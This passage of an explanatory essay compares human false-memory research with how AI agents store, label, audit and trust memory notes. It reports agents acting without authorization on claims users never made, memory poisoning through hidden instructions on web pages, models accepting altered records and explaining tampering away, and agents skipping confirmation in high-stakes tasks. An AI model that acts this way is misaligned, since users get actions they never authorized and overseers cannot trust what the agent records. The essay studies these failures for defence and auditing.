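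The improvement resembles the one Lindsay and Johnson found when they asked people where they remembered an object from, but the timing differs. They could ask at recall because people still had some information about the source. An agent's developer has to ask for the source when the agent writes the note, because a source missing from the note can't be recovered later unless somebody has kept the transcript.

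### Whether the reader uses it

A note that keeps its source is useful only if it changes what the agent does. In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a ready-made memory and a request that depended on it. They counted how often the agent acted on a claim the user had never made, and how often it correctly acted on one the user had made.

| What the agent saw | Acted without authorization | Acted correctly for the user |
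|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words, and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two figures in the first row had to be nearly equal because the agent saw the same text in both cases. The general warning made agents more hesitant about everything, including what the user had actually said.

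The third row is more worrying because the agent acted on the claim in 40.5% of cases, even though it could read in the same sentence that a third party had made it. People in misinformation experiments also fail to use information they have about a source, but they have to search their memories for it.

Labels worked much better. Each memory had one of three labels: "Authorized" for something the user had said, "Attested" for something the assistant had said, and "Unendorsed" for something from a tool or document. But the labelled prompts also explained what each label allowed the agent to do, while the prompts that gave the source only in words had no such explanation, so some of the benefit may come from the explanation. The researchers didn't test prompts that gave the source in words with a clear rule about when to ask the user, which would be a useful comparison.

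The last experiment combined all the steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. In between, Qwen3.7-Max read the original conversation and picked the numbered message that best supported each memory. The software already had a record of who sent each message, so a fixed rule could turn that choice into a label.

The agent took an unauthorized action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It succeeded on 139 of 350 legitimate tasks without labels and 140 with them. On the 70 pairs kept aside for a final test, unauthorized actions fell from 10 to 0 with labels, and successes stayed at 20. The true rate of unauthorized actions with labels may be above zero, since all the pairs come from 50 conversations and the confidence interval extends to 7.1%.

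A success rate of 40% is low, and labels can't raise it much because they can't restore details that were never stored. The writer had stored only 256 of the 350 details that users gave directly.

The rule that assigns the labels is also crude. A user can be wrong, and an airline's booking system may be a more reliable source on a flight than the passenger. Zhan and colleagues accept that developers will need different rules for different tools. The label determines what the agent may do with a claim but doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

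### Making the source a required field

Qwen could label the memories because it had the original conversation. If an agent rewrites notes whose transcripts are gone, it has to keep the labels along with the text, which is difficult when it merges notes. Suppose "does not fly" came from the user and "likes trains" was the agent's own inference. If the agent combines them into one line without keeping both labels, its guess will be treated as something the user said. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the most cautious label in the full process, the agent took no unauthorized actions, but it also completed none of the legitimate tasks.

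Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, make the source a condition for storing a claim, and base the idea on Johnson's framework. Their system, MemIR, keeps exact passages from the conversation, *S*, apart from the claims that a model derives from them. Every claim *x* must satisfy

$$\emptyset \neq \text{sup}(x) \subseteq S$$

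where sup(*x*) is the set of passages that support it. In other words, each claim must point to at least one passage. Only claims count as facts when the agent answers a question, and the agent has instructions to report insufficient evidence when they don't settle it.

On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.3, against 40.7 for the best of five other systems. It scored 37.5 on recognizing when it couldn't answer and 32.3 on resolving contradictions, against next-best scores of 25.0 and 20.6. On another benchmark's questions that require combining several facts, MemIR scored 70.2 and a rival scored 74.8. MemIR also searches and ranks memories in its own way, so the source requirement probably accounts for only part of these differences.

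*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes another system that stores citations with its memories and reports a score of 95.6% on LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory in chat assistants. Its developers haven't yet measured how much each of its three memories contributes, so the score isn't evidence that citations improve answers. Citations may still be useful, because a user who disagrees with a memory can check where it came from.

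People and agents both tend to keep a claim after losing its origin, and both do better when asked about the source. But a developer can program an agent's memory store to reject any entry that lacks a speaker and a date, while people, like the friend who heard about the winter flights, can't make their brains reject memories that lack these details. The required fields guarantee that a source is present, but a cited passage may not support the claim, and an agent may not notice an entry that somebody has inserted with a false label.

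## Whether an altered record is noticed

A false label does harm only if the reader doesn't notice that it is false. Suppose the friend had written the January remark in her diary, and somebody later changed the entry to "loves flying in winter". She could compare the entry with what she still remembers and might find that they don't match. An agent that opens an altered file in a new session usually has no memory of the conversation to compare it with. In experiments, though, people make surprisingly little use of their memories to catch such changes.

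### A word added to the list

Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, had students listen to lists of about 20 unrelated words and type each word into a computer file. The students then counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds with the screen off. Afterwards they got the file back, wrote down the words they had heard, and rated their confidence in each one. After three normal rounds, the researchers secretly added a word to the file while the students were counting in the fourth.

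All 72 students in the first experiment wrote down the added word, but 19 of them weren't fooled and gave it a confidence of 0%. Average confidence in the added word was 79% when it was in the middle of the list, close to the 89% for genuine words, and 46% when it was at the top. When the researchers said that they might have added a word, only 28% of the students who saw it in the middle and 53% of those who saw it at the top picked the right one. In a later experiment, 120 students judged the words one at a time with the file available. They accepted the added word 78% of the time and genuine words 98% of the time, and the added word's position made no clear difference.

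That experiment and another with 40 students also included a surprise test without the file. The students had to say whether each word had been on the last list:

| Students who said yes to | 40 students | 120 students |
|---|---|---|
| The added word | 60% | 48% |
| Words really on the last list | 66% | 70% |
| Words from the list before | 40% | 35% |
| New words | 2.5% | 4% |

Risko and colleagues conclude that the added word often became part of people's own memory. The comparison with new words exaggerates this effect, because the students had just read the added word in their file. Words from the previous list were familiar for a similar reason, and the difference between those and the added word was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some students may have correctly remembered seeing the word but misjudged where, as people do in misinformation experiments.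 Either way, many of them still accepted it after the file was gone.

### Warning people about the file

In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure in the same laboratory and online, and tried to make people more careful. In two experiments, they told people after the fourth round that they had added a word, then added another in the fifth. In a third, they told half the participants before the fourth round that the file would be unavailable, but gave it to them anyway.

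| Condition | People | Accepted the added word | Accepted a genuine word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, before the notice | 32 | 94% | 100% |
| Experiment 1, after the notice | the same 32 | 72% | 100% |
| Experiment 2, before the notice | 80 | 78% | 93% |
| Experiment 2, after the notice | the same 80 | 41% | 90% |
| Experiment 3, expecting the file | 80 | 66% | 94% |
| Experiment 3, not expecting the file | 80 | 44% | 91% |

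In a comparison group of 80 people given no notice, acceptance of the added word fell only from 65% to 58%. The notice therefore helped, without making people doubt the genuine words much more. But two in five people who knew about the first change still accepted the second.

The third experiment suggests that people told the words apart by checking the file against their own memory. Those who expected to manage without the file probably put more effort into remembering the list, so they had a better memory to check it against. Pereira and colleagues point out that getting the file back unexpectedly may also have made these people suspicious.

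The basic result appeared in all six experiments, but one research group ran them all, using lists of unrelated words that participants had no reason to care about.

### Swapped choices and altered statements

People also miss changes to records of their own opinions. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes secretly switched it for the other one, and asked people to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed 13% of the switches at the time. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) gives 26%, which presumably includes people who mentioned the switch only afterwards. Some participants justified their choice with details, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had. Psychologists call this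 failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

The effect has held up in other settings. Shoppers who tasted two jams missed about two-thirds of the switches, and in Wu's own experiment, 50 people choosing between AI-written answers missed 91% of 200 switches. People notice more changes when the record matters to them. In one study that Cochran and colleagues review, participants overlooked only about 15% of changes that made them appear to admit to misconduct such as shoplifting. When they reviewed their answers a week later, they overlooked 36%, as expected if they were checking the record against a fading memory.

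In 2016, Cochran and colleagues extended this work to eyewitnesses and called the result memory blindness. Cochran's *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (2015) appears to describe the first of their two experiments. In it, 186 students (165 of whom were included in the analysis) watched a slideshow of a theft and answered ten questions, such as how tall the thief was, on 15-point scales. Later they reviewed their answers, three of which Cochran had shifted by four points. When they answered the questions again, their answers to those three had moved an average of about one point towards the false version. When asked if the study had seemed odd, only 4% described anything close to its real purpose, although by the broadest measure 36% may have suspected something.

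Half the students believed that the answers they were reviewing came from another participant, and they changed their own answers at least as much as the other students did. The result is evidence that people trust a written record, but not that they trust it more when it is their own.

In the second experiment, witnesses picked a thief from six photographs and later saw a different face presented as their choice. More than half missed the switch. Of the witnesses who missed it, 54% chose differently when they saw the six photographs again, compared with 13% of those who noticed. The switch may not have caused all of that difference, since witnesses who remembered the thief poorly would be more likely both to miss the switch and to change their minds.

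### What there is to compare

Bayes' rule helps to explain why people with a memory of their own do so poorly, and why an agent may do worse. Let *n* be a note and *e* any evidence from outside it. The odds that somebody altered the note are

$$\frac{P(\text{altered}\mid n,e)}{P(\text{genuine}\mid n,e)}=\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{altered})}{P(\text{genuine})}}_{\text{how common alterations are}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(n\mid\text{altered})}{P(n\mid\text{genuine})}}_{\text{how the note reads}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(e\mid n,\text{altered})}{P(e\mid n,\text{genuine})}}_{\text{outside evidence}}$$

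For a person, the evidence *e* includes whether the content feels familiar. Risko's 120 students failed to recognize 96% of new words and 30% of genuine ones, so failing to recognize a word multiplies the odds that it is false by about 3.2. If one entry in 100 is false and all entries read alike, an unfamiliar entry has only about a 3% chance of being false. People forget genuine entries so often that trusting the file is usually reasonable. A warning raises the prior odds that an entry is false, and people can then use familiarity to decide which entries to doubt.

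A new session of an agent has no such feeling of familiarity. It can check whether other entries agree with the note, read the raw record if somebody kept one, or compare the file's hash, a short code computed from its text, with a hash saved from the original. Without any of these, the last factor is 1, and the agent can judge only how plausible the note is and whether the style looks right. Style is a weak guide because another copy of the same model would write the same way.

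People and agents respond differently to warnings. Pereira's notice mainly made people less likely to accept the false word, whereas the general warning that Zhan and colleagues tested made agents as wary of genuine claims as of false ones.

### Models that still have the original text

Wu also tested choice blindness in 15 language models. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly referred to the other answer as its choice. Nine models accepted the false version in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models did far better than the people in the same study, but they still had their original choice and reasons in the context and only needed to read them. When the context held the choice without the reasons, four models accepted the false version significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models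 still rejected the false version almost every time, so a record of the choice alone is enough for some models to notice the change.

A model that notices a mismatch may still depart from the record. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models notice a change in text they are still writing. As 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions, the test replaced every "the" in their answers with an odd word such as "scarf". Models remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of answers, depending on the model, but stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of answers overall. When they commented, they tended to give an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake by the user. These explanations resemble the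 reasons people gave for choosing a face they hadn't chosen.

This was a harsh test, since the replacements continued while the model was trying to comment on them, and nobody asked it about tampering. The models were also fairly small. The text after a replacement was harder for all 19 to predict, but this isn't evidence that they recognized an intrusion, because odd text is harder to predict wherever it comes from.

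Cetoli also cites an October 2025 study by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, in which models could partly distinguish their own output from words that the experimenters had inserted as if the models had written them. That ability would be useful within a session but is less likely to help with a saved note, because the new session has none of the processing that produced the original note.

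None of these experiments tested whether an agent would notice in a later session that its saved notes had been secretly edited. The nearest evidence is in *Memory Is a Derivation*, where distorting stored memories substantially changed later answers. The models evidently used many of the distorted memories, but the result doesn't show whether they doubted them.

### Outdated notes and misleading dates

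A note can also become false because the world changes. This should be easier to catch than a secret edit, since later conversations often contain evidence of the change. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STALE* with 400 scenarios. In one, a user who has told the assistant they live in Seattle later talks about arranging utilities for a Portland apartment but never mentions moving.

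The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the questions right. In scenarios like this one, it recognized the change 92% of the time when asked directly whether the old fact was still true, but only 30% of the time when the question was worded as if it were. Newer models may do better, but the gap suggests that a model may be able to spot a false note and yet rarely do so unless asked, much as people used what they knew about sources only when Lindsay and Johnson asked for it.

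Checking old notes when new information arrives may work better than waiting until the notes are needed. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that does this, deciding which old entries still hold. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, the score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four small Qwen3 models by giving them an outdated note alongside a reliable current source. For example, the note might place a meeting in Room A while the calendar showed Room B. The largest model never followed a plain outdated note, but always followed the version designed to look most current. The smallest followed the plain note in 19% of cases and the current-looking one in 63%. Larger models read dates more accurately, which probably made them more likely to follow a note with a wrong date. In another test, correct dates and sources raised the largest model's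 accuracy from 41% to 95%. It therefore matters that the software, rather than whoever writes the text, records the date of each entry.

These models are much smaller than those behind most commercial agents, and the experiment used fixed prompts instead of a working memory store. Its results also cast doubt on the idea that models are especially likely to follow text labelled as memory. The three smaller models followed the same wrong statement more often when it was labelled as a document than as a memory, and the largest showed no clear difference. However, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to keep an earlier answer presented as its own, and that this tendency almost disappeared when the answer was attributed to another model. Labelling text as a memory may well have a different effect from telling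 a model that it gave an answer itself.

Agents can also trust genuine notes too much. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) tested six frontier models with notes from harmless earlier sessions. After users had asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents also skipped it in simulated tasks where mistakes would be serious. A check for alterations would not catch this error, because the note is unaltered and the agent applies it too widely.

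### After the false entry is gone

Agents, like people, trust written records, and an agent often has less to check a record against. A false record can leave a lasting false memory in a person, but not in an agent. About half of Risko's students still accepted the added word once the file was gone, whereas deleting a false entry from an agent's store leaves no trace of it in the weights. Deleting a genuine entry also removes it completely, but the students could still recognize about 70% of the real words without their file.

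A false entry may have spread before anyone deletes it. It stays in the context of any session that has already read it, and the agent may have written further notes based on it. If the false entry "loves flying in winter" led the agent to add "book the December flights early" to another file, deleting the first entry leaves the second in place. The operator also has to find every later note based on the false one.

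## Version histories, frozen stores and audits

Suppose an operator discovers that "loves flying in winter" is false and wants to find every note the agent based on it. If the system logs what each session read and wrote, the operator can list the sessions that opened the file while it contained the false entry, then check everything those sessions wrote, though this is tedious. Nobody could do this for the friend, who may have unknowingly built other beliefs on a false memory.

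### Four abilities people lack

The operator can read the whole store, including entries that no question would have brought up. The operator can also compare an entry with its earlier versions, restore an earlier version, or freeze the store to prevent changes. People can't do any of this with their own memories, though written records allow some of it. A witness can sign a statement soon after a crime, and a court can compare it with later testimony, but the witness's memory can still change after the signing.

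Anthropic's memory stores offer all four, with limits:

| Ability | How it works | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | A developer can list, open and export every document | A full store is too big for anyone to read |
| Compare versions | Each change adds a version that records who made it and when | Anthropic may delete older versions after 30 days |
| Restore a version | The developer fetches the old text and writes it back | There is no restore command |
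| Forbid change | The developer attaches the store to a session as read-only, and the file system rejects the agent's writes | Other sessions may still have write access |

According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, only redaction can change a saved version. Each version identifies its author as a session, a human user, an API key (the credential a program uses to connect) or a service account. This shows who wrote the text, but not where the claim came from. If session 212 wrote "User lives in Seattle", the developer has to open that session's transcript to find out whether the user said so or the agent read it on a website. Anthropic keeps the transcripts until the developer deletes them.

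Under the 30-day rule, the notes that an agent rewrites most often, which have had the most chances to drift, are the first to lose their original wording. Anthropic always keeps the recent versions of a live document, however old they are, so a note that rarely changes may keep its history for much longer than a month. With nightly rewrites, though, the January wording of the note about flying may be gone by March. Developers can avoid this by exporting versions, but they have to do so before they know which ones they will need.

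Restoring an old version writes its text back, which adds a new version to the history. The new version lists the person who restored the text as its author, so anyone looking for the original author has to check earlier versions.

Read-only access is set on the link between a store and a session, so one agent may be unable to change a document that another agent, or a developer using the API, can edit. Archiving a store permanently blocks all changes, but no new session can then use it. Stores are writable by default. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that this is risky if the agent handles untrusted material, because hidden instructions on a web page could lead the agent to save something malicious, which later sessions would read as trusted memory.

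Redaction lets a developer remove a leaked password or a user's personal details from old versions. The history still shows who made the change and when, but the text, file path, size and hash are gone. Without the hash, nobody can use the history to confirm that a copy kept elsewhere is genuine. A company may have good legal reasons to redact, but each redaction leaves an auditor with less to check.

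### Rewriting into a new store

Anthropic's dreaming procedure avoids some of these problems because it works on a copy of the store and leaves the original unchanged. According to Anthropic, a job typically takes between a few minutes and a few hours. A developer can watch what the model reads and writes during the job and consult the transcript afterwards. If the job fails or the developer cancels it, the partly finished copy remains available for inspection. The developer can also ask the model to preserve certain content, but this instruction doesn't lock the file.

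People have no equivalent way to compare a memory with the previous night's version and reject any changes the brain made during sleep.

The comparison is possible only while the developer keeps both stores. Anthropic suggests switching sessions to the new store and then archiving or deleting the old one. Archiving is safer, because deleting a store also deletes its versions, so the developer loses the evidence of what the dream changed.

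A dream is also harder to check than an edit. If an agent changes one line, comparing the old and new versions shows that line. If a model merges 40 notes into 12 during a dream, nearly every line will be different, and the developer has to work out which old notes each new one came from.

### How much there is to read

Anthropic allowed 2,000 documents per store in June 2026 and has since raised the limit to 10,000. *Claude Managed Agents Memory Stores*, a set of independent notes on the October documentation, still gives a maximum of 100 kB per document, or about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A store can therefore hold about 250 million tokens, up from about 50 million. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 12,500 hours to read a full store, or about six years of full-time work.

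Few stores will come close to their size limit, but even stores far below it can be too big for an auditor. In an experiment in *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one memory system wrote an average of 471 entries per user, each about 1,000 characters long, and together they were too long for the model that was supposed to read them. Anthropic's limits allow a store about 2,000 times that size.

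An auditor who manages to read an entry can ask whether it matches the record of what happened and, separately, whether it explains what the agent does.

### Is the entry true to the record?

*Memory Is a Derivation* introduced a procedure called DerivAudit for the first of these questions. It breaks each memory into the separate claims that all have to hold, and counts the memory as supported only if the evidence supports every one of them:

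$$Y(m,E)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } E \text{ supports every claim } o \in O(m)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *O(m)* is the set of claims in memory *m*, and *E* is the evidence. The memory "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of a move, a new job, and the job being the reason for the move. A conversation may well contain evidence of the first two but not the third.

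The researchers applied this to 400 unedited memories that models in memory-writing systems had written from conversations in two public benchmarks. None came from agents working for customers. The researchers first checked each memory against only the passages it cited, then added up to 12 passages found by searching the earlier conversation. The cited passages alone were insufficient for 42.5% of memories in one benchmark and 51.0% in the other. The wider search found the missing support for about 60% of those, but 17% to 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. A few of these may have had support that the search missed. Two models labeled the memories independently, and people who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with 96% of them.

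One unsupported memory was about a woman called Sharon Brown. The conversation mentioned that she hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, that she had a supportive social network. According to the memory, she was actively building the academy with her network's support. The error is easy to miss because both parts have some basis in the conversation.

Three other models then decided which memories to let into the store. Of the 391 memories with usable labels, 78 lacked support. The first three columns give the share of those 78 that each model admitted. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of unsupported memories among all those the model admitted after the fullest check.

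| Gatekeeper | Saw citations only | Also saw wider history | Also checked how the claims fit together | Unsupported share of admitted memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% | 17% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 18% |

Without a gatekeeper, 20% of the stored memories would have been unsupported. The fullest check therefore improved the store only a little, even though it admitted more than 90% of the valid memories. Much larger models might do better, but the paper reports no tests of them.

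Showing the models more history made two of them more likely to accept unsupported memories. A separate experiment helps explain why. The researchers gave the models false combinations of facts, along with passages that made each fact plausible on its own, and the models accepted 65% to 88% of the combinations. When the researchers replaced those passages with irrelevant ones, the models accepted only 0% to 10%. The models apparently treated evidence for each fact as evidence for the combination.

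Asking for more detailed checks can also make a model reject valid memories. When Gemma had to verify four additional true claims, its acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

Entries that pass the first check can still go wrong later. The researchers followed memories through four rounds of rewriting and counted how many had changes to an event's timing or its certainty (whether it was planned, uncertain or done). With Gemma as the writer, the share of memories with altered timing rose from 8.4% to 69.7%, and the share with altered certainty rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen, both ended above 90%. The set of memories and the writer's settings also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

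### Does the entry explain what the agent does?

An agent can ignore an accurate memory entry, or base every booking on a false one. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measured how often agents act on what they retrieve, using office tasks that required a fact from an earlier session, such as the refund a customer had agreed to. In the hardest tasks, the fact changed along the way and the agent had to use the latest value. A similarity search retrieved that value for GPT-4.1-mini in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them (55%). The automatic scoring slightly undercounted use, so the true rate is probably a little higher.

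The search often returned the old value with the new one, which probably explains many of the failures. But in tasks that required combining several facts, the agent also failed to use up to half of the facts it held, even when it had the complete transcript. An auditor who found the right refund in the store and confirmed that the agent had retrieved it would still have been wrong almost half the time about what the agent did. GPT-4.1-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may use their notes more reliably.

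Ma and colleagues found a different gap between what a store contains and what an agent does with it. They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback or an early experience that still affected their decisions. An agent helped each user with 31 tasks that could reveal these characteristics but didn't ask about them. A model then tried to infer the characteristics from the agent's memory, and another model scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

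| What the agent stored | Score from the whole store | Score from the five best search results |
|---|---|---|
| Every message, word for word | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Linked notes (A-Mem) | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Entries chosen by a trained model (Mem-T) | 0.13, because most stores were too long to read | 0.47 |

The agents with memory completed 99.9% of the tasks, and so did an agent without it, so the completion rate can't be used to judge what was in the store or whether it mattered. The notes affected style more. In a later test of how well answers suited a particular user, agents with memory averaged 3.72 to 3.77 out of 5 on three relevant measures, compared with 3.39 without memory.

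The store in the first row of the table kept every message, yet it scored only 0.62. The remaining loss must come from the model reading the store or from users who never revealed enough. This suggests that the memory systems are to blame for less of what the auditor couldn't recover than Ma and colleagues claim. A-Mem did well by comparison, since it kept less than half as much text and scored almost the same. The word-for-word store also scored only 0.45 on one-off events, which Ma and colleagues found the hardest to recover. They suggest that writers fail to preserve the link between an event and its consequences, but that can't explain the low score of a store that kept everything the user said.

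The drop from the first column to the second matters more for an audit. An auditor who reads everything may expect the agent to act on notes that its own search won't bring up. Logs of what the agent opened help with this. Anthropic's system records each read of a memory file in the session's record.

A stronger test is to change the entry and see whether the behaviour changes. For a store *M*, an entry *m* and an action *a*, the effect of the entry is

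$$\Delta = P(a \mid M) - P(a \mid M \setminus \{m\})$$

where the second term is the probability of the same action after somebody has deleted the entry. An operator can copy the store, remove "does not fly", run the booking again several times and count the train tickets. Nobody can remove one memory from the friend and ask her again. *Memory Is a Derivation* did something close to this, holding everything else constant while supplying a correct memory, a distorted one or none. Distorted memories raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, though the questions were ones that depended on that memory.

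If deleting an entry doesn't change the agent's behavior, that doesn't prove the entry is harmless. When two notes both say "always book trains", deleting either one alone changes nothing, so the operator would have to remove both to see their effect.

### What freezing protects

A frozen store can't drift through rewriting, and some results make freezing look attractive. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a good set of lessons for household tasks and then let a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, keep updating them. The lessons became less useful to all three models that used them. Freezing the store after GPT-5.4 finished would have prevented that decline.

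Append-only stores, which allow additions but no changes, also preserve information that looks unimportant at the time. *AMBER* (2026) studied web agents that overwrite their memory at each step. When a website rejected an action, the error message was still in 25.6% of the agents' memories two steps later and in 0.8% five steps later. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents with an append-only memory.

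But a note can become wrong even when its text is frozen, because the task can change. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which two markers move as mirror images, and the direction that brings them together reverses between levels. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent worked out the direction on level 4 and carried it into level 5, where it was wrong. No audit of the level 4 notes could have caught this, because they were correct for level 4. The repair that worked replaced the fixed direction with one the agent had to supply each time. Similarly, a note about travel could be an instruction to ask about flying rather than a stored answer.

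An accurate note can also go out of date. Suppose the user gets over a dislike of winter flights the next autumn. The January note still accurately records the January conversation, but it will now lead the agent to book the wrong tickets.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to stores that keep such entries in use. In one test, a program had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and at some point the correct choices reversed without notice. A second version used real files, and a third used changing user preferences. The figures are the share of correct choices during the complete reversal, except in the last row, where a language model answered questions about updated facts.

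| Test | No memory | Append-only | Newest entry replaces the old one | Contradicted entries withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools | 0.309 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.950 |
| Choosing tools, with real files | 0.298 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.950 |
| User preferences | 0.837 | 0.138 | – | 0.872 |
| Questions about updated facts | – | 0.583 | 0.890 | 0.890 |

In the first three tests, the append-only store was worse than no memory. A frozen store would presumably do no better, since it couldn't add the new facts. In the tool tests, replacing old entries failed as badly as appending new ones, because the system saved only successful choices and had nothing new to save until it happened to succeed with a different tool.

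A more important limitation is that fixed scripts, not a language model, made the choices in the first three tests. A script follows an old entry when it finds one, while a model might not. Only the test in the last row used a language model, and it has no figure for an agent without memory. It shows that old entries do harm, but not that they make a store worse than having no memory at all.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition that helps to separate these cases. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η the chance that it then follows it, and *b* the benefit it gets from entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

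$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

In the scripted tests, η was high by design, but for language models it depends on the model and on what else is in the context. Hu and Ramachandran found that their four small models followed an outdated note in 92% to 100% of cases when they had no other source. When the store held both the old and the new value, the two smaller models followed the old one half the time and the two larger ones almost never did. Putting the outdated note first made the smallest model 22 points more likely to follow it and the largest 11 points less likely. Freezing a store therefore doesn't fix how a model will use it, and changing the model can change the effect of every note.

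The benefit *b* differs just as much between tasks. In Mishra and Mishra's experiment, an agent without memory failed every task that depended on an earlier session, so even a store full of outdated values was far better than no memory. In Zhou and colleagues' preference test, an agent without memory was already right most of the time, so adding memory could correct few answers and could make many wrong. Even the best memory design did no better overall than the agent without memory.

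Mishra and Mishra's results also suggest that an agent can keep old entries and still use the latest value if it can see their order. The agent used the latest value in 95% to 100% of tasks when it had the complete transcripts in chronological order. It did so in only 35% to 70% with a similarity search over the same history, because the search mixed old and new values without showing which came last. With stores that overwrote old facts, it succeeded in 75% to 100%. Complete transcripts are expensive, however, and gave about a quarter to just over a third as much improvement per dollar as the most economical design.

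### Keeping old entries out of use

A memory store can keep its full history without showing it to the agent. *MoM* (2026) describes a store that has one current value for each fact, linked to the values it replaced. If a runner's best five-kilometre time improves from 27:12 to 25:50, the agent sees only 25:50. If the runner later says that the new time was a mistake, the system can follow the link and restore 27:12.

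Zhou and colleagues' system, TEPA, likewise moves contradicted entries to an archive that the agent doesn't normally search. It has to decide when the evidence against an entry is strong enough. For an entry with *s* successes and *f* failures, it estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

and withdraws the entry if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. On its own, that rule would be slow. An entry that had worked 20 times would have to fail 49 times before the system gave up on it. TEPA therefore also looks at recent results and withdraws an entry that has worked only once in its last three uses. This catches a sudden change quickly, but a run of bad luck could remove a good entry, which is one reason to archive entries instead of deleting them.

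Both designs have to match entries that are about the same thing. This is easy for "best five-kilometre time" but harder for "would rather not fly if there is another way" and "took the plane to Bergen, loved it". Zhou and colleagues used fixed rules for matching in their tests, and they accept that open-ended notes will be harder to match.

Withdrawing or restoring one entry also leaves its consequences in place. *PACMI* (2026) adapts an old AI technique called truth maintenance, in which a program records which conclusions rest on which premises and retracts the conclusions when a premise fails. Classical versions either keep a conclusion or retract it, whereas PACMI lowers an entry's validity by degrees, which makes the agent less likely to retrieve it. If "loves flying in winter" turns out to be false, "book the December flights early" can then lose validity too, without the operator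 having to search every session. But the notes are in ordinary language, so a language model has to judge how new evidence affects them, and the DerivAudit results suggest that models often accept connections the record doesn't support.

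## Whether values lie in the memory store or the weights

An operator can find out what a note does by deleting it and rerunning a task, and can also replace all the notes at once. Developers can export the files in Anthropic's memory stores and share a store among several agents, so they can give one agent's notes to a different model, or give the same model different notes or none. These two swaps help show whether a disposition (something the agent reliably tends to do or refuse) comes from the store or the weights.

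### Two swaps

Suppose an agent that books travel always asks the user before buying a non-refundable ticket. It may have learned this in training, or it may have written itself a note after a user complained.

| Swap | If the agent still asks | If the agent stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| Same store, different model | The note is enough, or training gave both models the habit | The habit depended on the first model's weights, or on how that model read the note |
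| Same model, empty store | The weights are enough without the note | The habit needed something in the store |

Either swap can be ambiguous on its own, so a good experiment runs both. Let *b(W, M)* be the chance that an agent with weights *W* and store *M* asks first. The store's effect on that model is

$$E_W = b(W,M)-b(W,\varnothing)$$

where ∅ is an empty store. If *E* is about the same for every model, the store carries its effect from one model to the next. If *E* differs a lot, the habit belongs to the combination, and the question of where it lies has no single answer.

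Most agents also have a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. It often includes a persona, a description of who the agent is supposed to be. Like the memory store, the persona is text, but the agent usually can't change it. An experimenter has to hold the persona fixed or vary it separately from the store.

### The same notes with a different model

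In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran both swaps on three open-weight models. The agent had to pick an option that followed the rules in 96 multiple-choice problems from 12 regulated fields, then stick to it when somebody objected. Each model received the same short persona, which described rules as non-negotiable, and the same three memories of resisting pressure, including one of declining a manager's request to skip a verification step.

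| Model | Complied without persona and memories | Complied with them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 |
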